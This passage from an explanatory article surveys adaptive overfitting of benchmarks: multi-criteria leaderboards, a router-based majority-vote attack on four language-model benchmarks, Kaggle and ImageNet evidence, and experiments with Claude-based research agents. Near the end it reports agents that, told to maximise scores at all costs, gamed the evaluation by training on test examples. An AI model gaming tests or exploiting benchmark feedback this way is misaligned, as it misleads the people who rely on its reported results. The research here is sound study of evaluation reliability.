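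Restricting the weightings so that users can compare models on only one criterion at a time helps, because each criterion then has its own short series of records. With ten criteria and a two-point margin, at most 501 submissions can set a new record, and the number of criteria, d, would have to be of order k for the bias to grow as sqrt(k). But a user who cares about both coding and mathematics could no longer ask which model is best overall.

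Allouah and Duchi also simulated the construction with 2,000 coin-toss labels, 36 criteria and 4,096 submissions. Changing the weighting each round revealed the luck of all 4,095 random predictors, whereas a single weighting would reveal only that of the roughly nine that set a new record. At the 90th percentile of 1,000 runs, the error in the reported best score after a final majority vote was more than four times as large with changing weightings as with a single one. The error was still small, because the construction divides each predictor's luck by 192 to keep it well within the margin. By the Φ formula for the majority-vote attack, the final vote would get about 79% of the labels right, but the reported score would be off by only about 0.3 points.

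### A Ladder for several criteria

The log k result for fixed d comes from a rule called the Frontier Ladder. The organiser keeps a set of past score profiles and adds a new one only if, under some permitted weighting, it beats every profile in the set by a margin. As in the Shaky Ladder, the organiser adds noise to the comparisons and to the profiles it keeps. The frontier capacity limits how many profiles the organiser can add.

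The organiser has to check all permitted weightings, not just the one a user has asked for. Suppose the first model is perfect on criterion 1 and useless on criterion 2, and the second model is the reverse. An organiser who discarded the second model because the current user cares only about criterion 1 would give a badly wrong answer to the next user, who cares only about criterion 2.

Even with few criteria, the Frontier Ladder's guarantee requires many examples when the organiser wants small errors. The required number grows like (1/error)^(d/2 + 2), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of criteria. Halving the error takes about six times as many examples with one criterion, 23 times as many with five and 128 times as many with ten. If the number of criteria is large compared with log k, the organiser does better by adding noise to every answer and ignoring the frontier.

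### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi used archived results from four benchmarks to test the effect of richer feedback. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, come from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source framework for testing models on many tasks in a standard format. The others are LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit leaks into training data, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models with downloadable parameters. The snapshots date from 2024 and 2025, but the attack exploits disagreements between models, so the models' age matters little.

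For each benchmark, Allouah and Duchi divided the examples into three parts: one for choosing two models to mix, a test set that the attacker could query, and a set of fresh examples to stand in for the population. They chose two strong models that made different mistakes, such as Grok 4 and o3 on HELM Capabilities. They then used the earlier attack of mixing two models. The attacker submits the two models, then many routers, each of which uses a random rule to choose which model answers each prompt. The attacker uses the feedback to select among these rules, and the final router follows the majority of those selected.

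The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. In each of 250 trials, Allouah and Duchi split the examples anew into test and fresh sets but kept the same two models and the same routers.

The study compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the organiser announces a router's average score only if it is a new record, and the attacker selects the record-setters. With multi-criteria feedback, the organiser publishes a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker then selects the published routers whose average beats the midpoint between the two original models.

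With multi-criteria feedback of this kind, the organiser publishes somewhat more than the theorem requires. If one model scores 90% and 10% on two tasks, and another scores 10% and 90%, then a third that scores 45% on both is not the best under any weighting of the tasks, because one of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 50%. The organiser would still publish the third model, since neither of the others is at least as good on both tasks.

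In the table, the score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published average and the best average on fresh examples, and each figure is the 90th percentile over the 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the test set but not on fresh examples.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Test examples | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
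|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on fresh examples in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank on the test set was 1.3 with multi-criteria feedback and 3.2 with single-score feedback, but its average rank on fresh examples was 5.7 with both.

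The difference comes from how many routers the organiser published. On HELM Capabilities, the organiser published about 1,018 random routers per trial under multi-criteria feedback and about two per trial under single-score feedback. On HELM Lite, which has the most criteria, the organiser published almost 13,000 per trial under multi-criteria feedback, but only two across all 250 trials under single-score feedback. The single-score attack on HELM Lite therefore had almost no published routers to select from and produced only two false winners.

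The multi-criteria attack failed in a few trials because the attacker needs the scores of both original models to calculate the midpoint, and sometimes did not have them. The organiser did not publish a model's scores if an earlier submission was at least as good on every task. On all four benchmarks, the false-winner rate exactly equals the share of trials in which both models' scores were visible, so the attack seems to have succeeded essentially every time the attacker had both.

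The score gaps are harder to interpret because they include sampling noise as well as overfitting. On HELM Lite, the single-score gap was 2.0 points even though that attack almost never received usable feedback. LiveBench has only 204 test examples, so large gaps are likely there under any feedback. The difference in gap between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence, and it ranges from 2.5 points on HELM Capabilities to 8.5 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

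### Requiring a clear improvement

An organiser could respond by publishing only clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi repeated the attack with a required margin of improvement. With multi-criteria feedback, a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than that margin under some weighting of the criteria. With single-score feedback, it had to beat the record average by the same margin.

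On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point reduced the false-winner rate from 56.0% to 8.4% for single-score feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for multi-criteria feedback, which reports five scores. Random routers rarely improve the plain average by half a point, but multi-criteria feedback gives them many more chances to improve some weighted average of the five scores by that much.

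Larger margins reduced the false-winner rates further. However, the organiser also withholds real improvements smaller than the margin, so the published best score falls behind the true one. On HELM Capabilities, LiveBench and HELM Lite, the error under multi-criteria feedback eventually rose again as the margin grew. These experiments used exact scores, so they don't show how well the Frontier Ladder's added noise works.

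### Whether developers run into this

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness arises in ordinary development. Their attacker submits thousands of random routers and deliberately combines them, whereas a developer with several scores may look at only a few of those scores. Real models may also be too similar for many different ones to rank first as the weighting changes. If a model that is better at coding is usually better at mathematics too, most weightings have the same winner, and the frontier capacity in practice could be far below the worst case.

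To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the development of later models, then check whether the gains persist on fresh examples. The reassuring results from contests and benchmarks with a single score can't answer this question, because developers there had only one ranking to improve in.

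## How far ordinary development falls short of the worst case

When developers reuse a test set without trying to exploit it, the bias is usually far smaller than attacks can produce. Two 2019 studies from the University of California, Berkeley showed this by comparing scores on reused test sets with scores on data for which developers had received no feedback. In 2026, two other groups ran controlled experiments, one on tuning and one on AI research agents.

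### Public and private scores on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compares every submission's public leaderboard score with its private one. Most organisers split the test examples between the two leaderboards at random, so apart from chance, the amount by which the public score exceeds the private score is a direct estimate of the bias.

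Of these contests, 34 used accuracy as the score. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the meta-analysis also analyzes the top 10% separately. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, this group's public accuracy exceeded its private accuracy by about one percentage point, after 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public examples. The weighted vote would gain 24 points with the same number of queries on the same number of random binary labels. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples, or nearly eight per example, yet its top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

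These totals overstate how much any one team could learn, because they combine submissions from many teams, and each team saw only its own scores and every other team's best score.

A more sensitive test in the same study did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, it calculates how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four largest accuracy contests, improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as expected from adaptive overfitting. But the gaps of similar submissions are correlated, and with hundreds of thousands of examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

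Five accuracy contests had larger average gaps. One had a non-random split, another drew its roughly 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. The meta-analysis treats all five as exceptions, which is debatable for tiny public test sets because the theory predicts the most bias there. However, the gap in these contests shrank among the very best submissions, and overfitting should have made it grow.

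Kaggle contestants also know that the private part of the test set decides the prizes, so they have a reason not to overfit the public part. Researchers who publish results on an ordinary benchmark usually lack this incentive because they aren't scored on a private test set.

### New images for old benchmarks

If a benchmark has no private portion, someone has to build a new test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built one of 10,000 images for ImageNet and one of 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures closely, taking images from the same sources and giving label checkers the same instructions.

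Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

AlexNet, the neural network that won ImageNet's 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% accuracy on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If developers had made much of their progress since AlexNet by fitting the old images, the gap should have shrunk.

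The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how often human checkers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy on these versions ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy on the original set to 2.1 points above it.

This design can detect overfitting that grows as developers keep using a test set, but Recht and colleagues warn that it would miss a loss of accuracy that is the same for every model. Such a loss is unlikely to explain much of the fall in accuracy, given AlexNet's result. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* points out that AlexNet's creators developed it on the 2010 edition of ImageNet, so they may not have adapted it to the 2012 images at all. It still lost 12.5 points, more than the 10.7 lost by the top model.

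A small bias could still have escaped notice, because harder images tend to lower accuracy by more points for a model at 57% than for one at 83%. In the simplest version of Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty, the shift that lowered AlexNet to 44.0% would have lowered the top model to 73.7%, 1.5 points above its actual result. Noise, a different mix of easy and hard images, or overfitting could explain the difference.

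### Tuning directly on the test set

Textbooks tell developers never to use the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measures the effect of doing so.

In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings and scored them on a validation set and a test set of equal size. The inflation is the test accuracy of the model with the best test score minus that of the model with the best validation score. Since both sets come from the same random split, the two ways of choosing produce equally good models on average, so the average inflation equals the average bias.

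They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST-1D, a small synthetic dataset modeled on handwritten-digit recognition, and three language tasks: CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) and RTE (does one sentence follow from another?).

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Range over the eight designs | Luck of the best of 30 equally good, independent models | Changes in ranking |
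|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 | none |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 | one swap |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 | one swap |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 | none |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 | none |

The fifth column gives the inflation that the normal approximation predicts from each benchmark's size and average accuracy. Actual inflation was between a quarter and a half of that figure, partly because real settings differ in quality, so the best one often scores highest on both sets. On CIFAR-10, inflation was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because the same model scored highest on both. On MRPC, it was zero in 13% of runs. In the majority-vote attack, by contrast, all the submissions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck.

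Both swaps in the rankings were between neighbouring designs that scored less than a third of a point apart, and the top design never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test-set tuning, and that rankings can still be reliable when everyone tunes the same way.

Rankings can change when only some developers tune on the test set. On MRPC, the top design scored 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If only the runner-up's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and taken first place.

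The study provides little evidence about adaptive search, because random settings don't depend on earlier scores. Only the final choice depends on the scores, so the relevant rate for the bias is sqrt(log k / n) rather than sqrt(k/n).

### Research agents that make hundreds of queries

Bertran, Roth and Wu studied adaptive search by agents running on Claude Opus in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). The agents changed a training program, trained a model, requested its score on a hidden test set (which the paper calls a validation set) and decided what to try next. They repeated this up to several hundred times on each of eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census records. The researchers used a separate set of examples, from which the agents got no feedback, to estimate performance on the population.

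Scores on the two sets stayed close on all eight tasks. By comparison, the weighted vote would gain almost ten percentage points of accuracy from 300 queries on 5,000 coin-toss labels, as many labels as the smaller test sets have.

Bertran and colleagues also measured how much information the agents' solutions contained. Whenever an agent reached a new best score, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without seeing any test scores or original code. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's score was within 5% of the original or better. A 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 lists little more than the layer sizes, the learning rate and a few other standard choices. With a blank summary, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the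 progress depended on the information in the summary.

In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the best so far. They had 50 queries and had to stop after seven improvements. On all eight tasks, they did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With feedback this limited, the usual count of transcripts bounds the bias at 4.7 points on 5,000 examples. The measured gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

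The rebuilding test could miss several points of overfitting, because if the original model is right 94% of the time, a rebuilt model at 89.3% still passes. The guarantee for a 32-token summary is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows a bias of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, while real summaries use a much smaller set of phrases.

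The comparison with unseen examples is better evidence, but it measures only the overfitting that the agents added. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both sets are halves of each benchmark's standard evaluation data. If years of published research have overfitted that data, and Claude has learned the resulting methods, this would inflate the scores on both halves equally.

### Models that make the same mistakes

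The majority-vote attack needs submissions whose errors are independent, so that small gains add up over many votes, but real models tend to be wrong on the same examples. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. With independent errors and the same accuracies, the figure would be 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so the choice among them makes no difference on almost a third of the test set.

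Models found by automated search also make similar predictions. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for good network designs on CIFAR-10, choosing new candidates based on earlier results. In a random sample of these candidates, average accuracy was 96.8% and pairs of models agreed on 97.5% of examples. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 93.8%.

For models fixed in advance, the standard union bound guarantees that 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 models with ImageNet-like accuracy to within one point of their true accuracy. If the models agree on 85% of images, the guarantee covers roughly four times as many. It covers 100 million if some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent. Real models also share errors on the harder images, which should raise the number further, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* objects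 that this kind of assumption is difficult to verify.

These figures don't carry over directly to adaptive queries, for which the similarity would have to be much higher. Analysts also don't have to submit similar models. They can produce as many different submissions as they like by mixing two models at random, as in the router attack.

### Analysts who use only part of the feedback

The attack also assumes that the analyst can use every past score to build the final submission. People rarely do this. They may respond only to clear improvements, as the Ladder does, or lose track of old results.

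Zrnic and Hardt's bound for forgetful analysts grows only logarithmically with k. They also show that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, fits their definitions of restricted analysts in some settings. This may help explain why gradient descent overfits less than a method with so many adaptive steps could.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* calls the idea that researchers have short memories interesting but ultimately untestable. When the analyst is an agent, however, an experimenter can control what it knows. The one-bit experiment by Bertran and colleagues shows that agents can find good models without using most of the information in the scores. The small gaps in the runs with full scores suggest that those agents gained little from the extra information, though the experiment doesn't show that they ignored it.

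### Solutions with short descriptions

A majority vote over random lists combines thousands of separate guesses, and the only short way to describe it is through the scores that produced it. A useful training method can usually be described briefly, so the information bound depends on the length of that description, regardless of how many queries came before it.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* measures this length as the number of bits an imagined expert referee needs to reproduce the result. The referee knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. "Train with momentum 0.9" is a short description because momentum was well known when ImageNet's test set appeared. Batch normalisation came later and needs a full explanation, since researchers may have adopted it partly because it did well on that test set. The referee also trains from a different random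 seed, so a lucky seed doesn't count as part of the method.

For the ImageNet model ResNet-152, the estimated description length ranges from 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on the counting method and whether the referee already knows AlexNet. That is as much information as 27 to 66 exact accuracy scores on 50,000 images. The model's measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among its five best guesses, is 4.5%. Under the bound, the population error is at most 7.4% with the shorter description and 9.5% with the longer one.

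This rules out a collapse on new data, but with the longer description the true error could still be slightly more than twice the measured error. Unlike the sleeping referee, the agents that rebuilt models from 32 tokens had learned from many papers written after the test sets appeared. A single token, such as the name of a modern optimiser, can therefore carry information from earlier test scores that the token count leaves out.

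Mania and colleagues think the full explanation probably combines several of these mechanisms, along with the number of classes. The mechanisms are hard to separate in practice because developers who follow similar recipes also produce similar models.

### Whether rankings outlast scores

Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats the ranking of models, rather than their absolute scores, as the real scientific output of a benchmark. The ImageNet replication is good evidence for this view, because accuracy fell by more than ten points but the order of the models hardly changed. Tuning on the test set also raised every design's score by a similar amount.

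Similar errors also make comparisons between models more precise. If two models agree on 85% of 50,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points. With 62% agreement, it could be as high as 0.28 points.

But rankings are unreliable when models are nearly tied. The Kaggle meta-analysis compares scores instead of ranks because a little noise can reorder contestants with almost the same score, even without any overfitting. Reliable rankings also depend on everyone having overfitted about equally. The router attack put false winners at the top of four language-model benchmarks because only the attacker was exploiting the scores.

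### Incentives and automated search

Developers have strong reasons to exploit a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* cites Goodhart's law, a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure.

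Automated search could make overfitting easier. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work in which search programs that learn from past scores substantially overfitted a validation set. Bertran and colleagues describe a large 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer of hyperparameter searches. Overfitting in those searches was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse on new data than simple defaults.

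Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their own agents overfit by telling them to maximise the score at all costs and letting them see the test examples and labels. On several tasks, they also shrank the test set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the agent's new best score was more than 10% better than its score on unseen data. In all 38, an agent working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the result.

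The agents did this by training on the test examples, which is ordinary leakage, not overfitting through accuracy queries. Because the instructions and the access changed together, the experiment doesn't show what agents under the same pressure would do if they could see only scores.

Training time also limited the number of queries. Each model on the GPU tasks took five to ten minutes to train, so 300 queries could take two days. A majority vote needs no new training, so an agent that already has a few good models can combine their predictions and submit the results as fast as the organiser will score them. Since combining models is a standard way to improve accuracy, an agent could do this without intending an attack. Neither 2026 study tested an agent that makes thousands of such queries.
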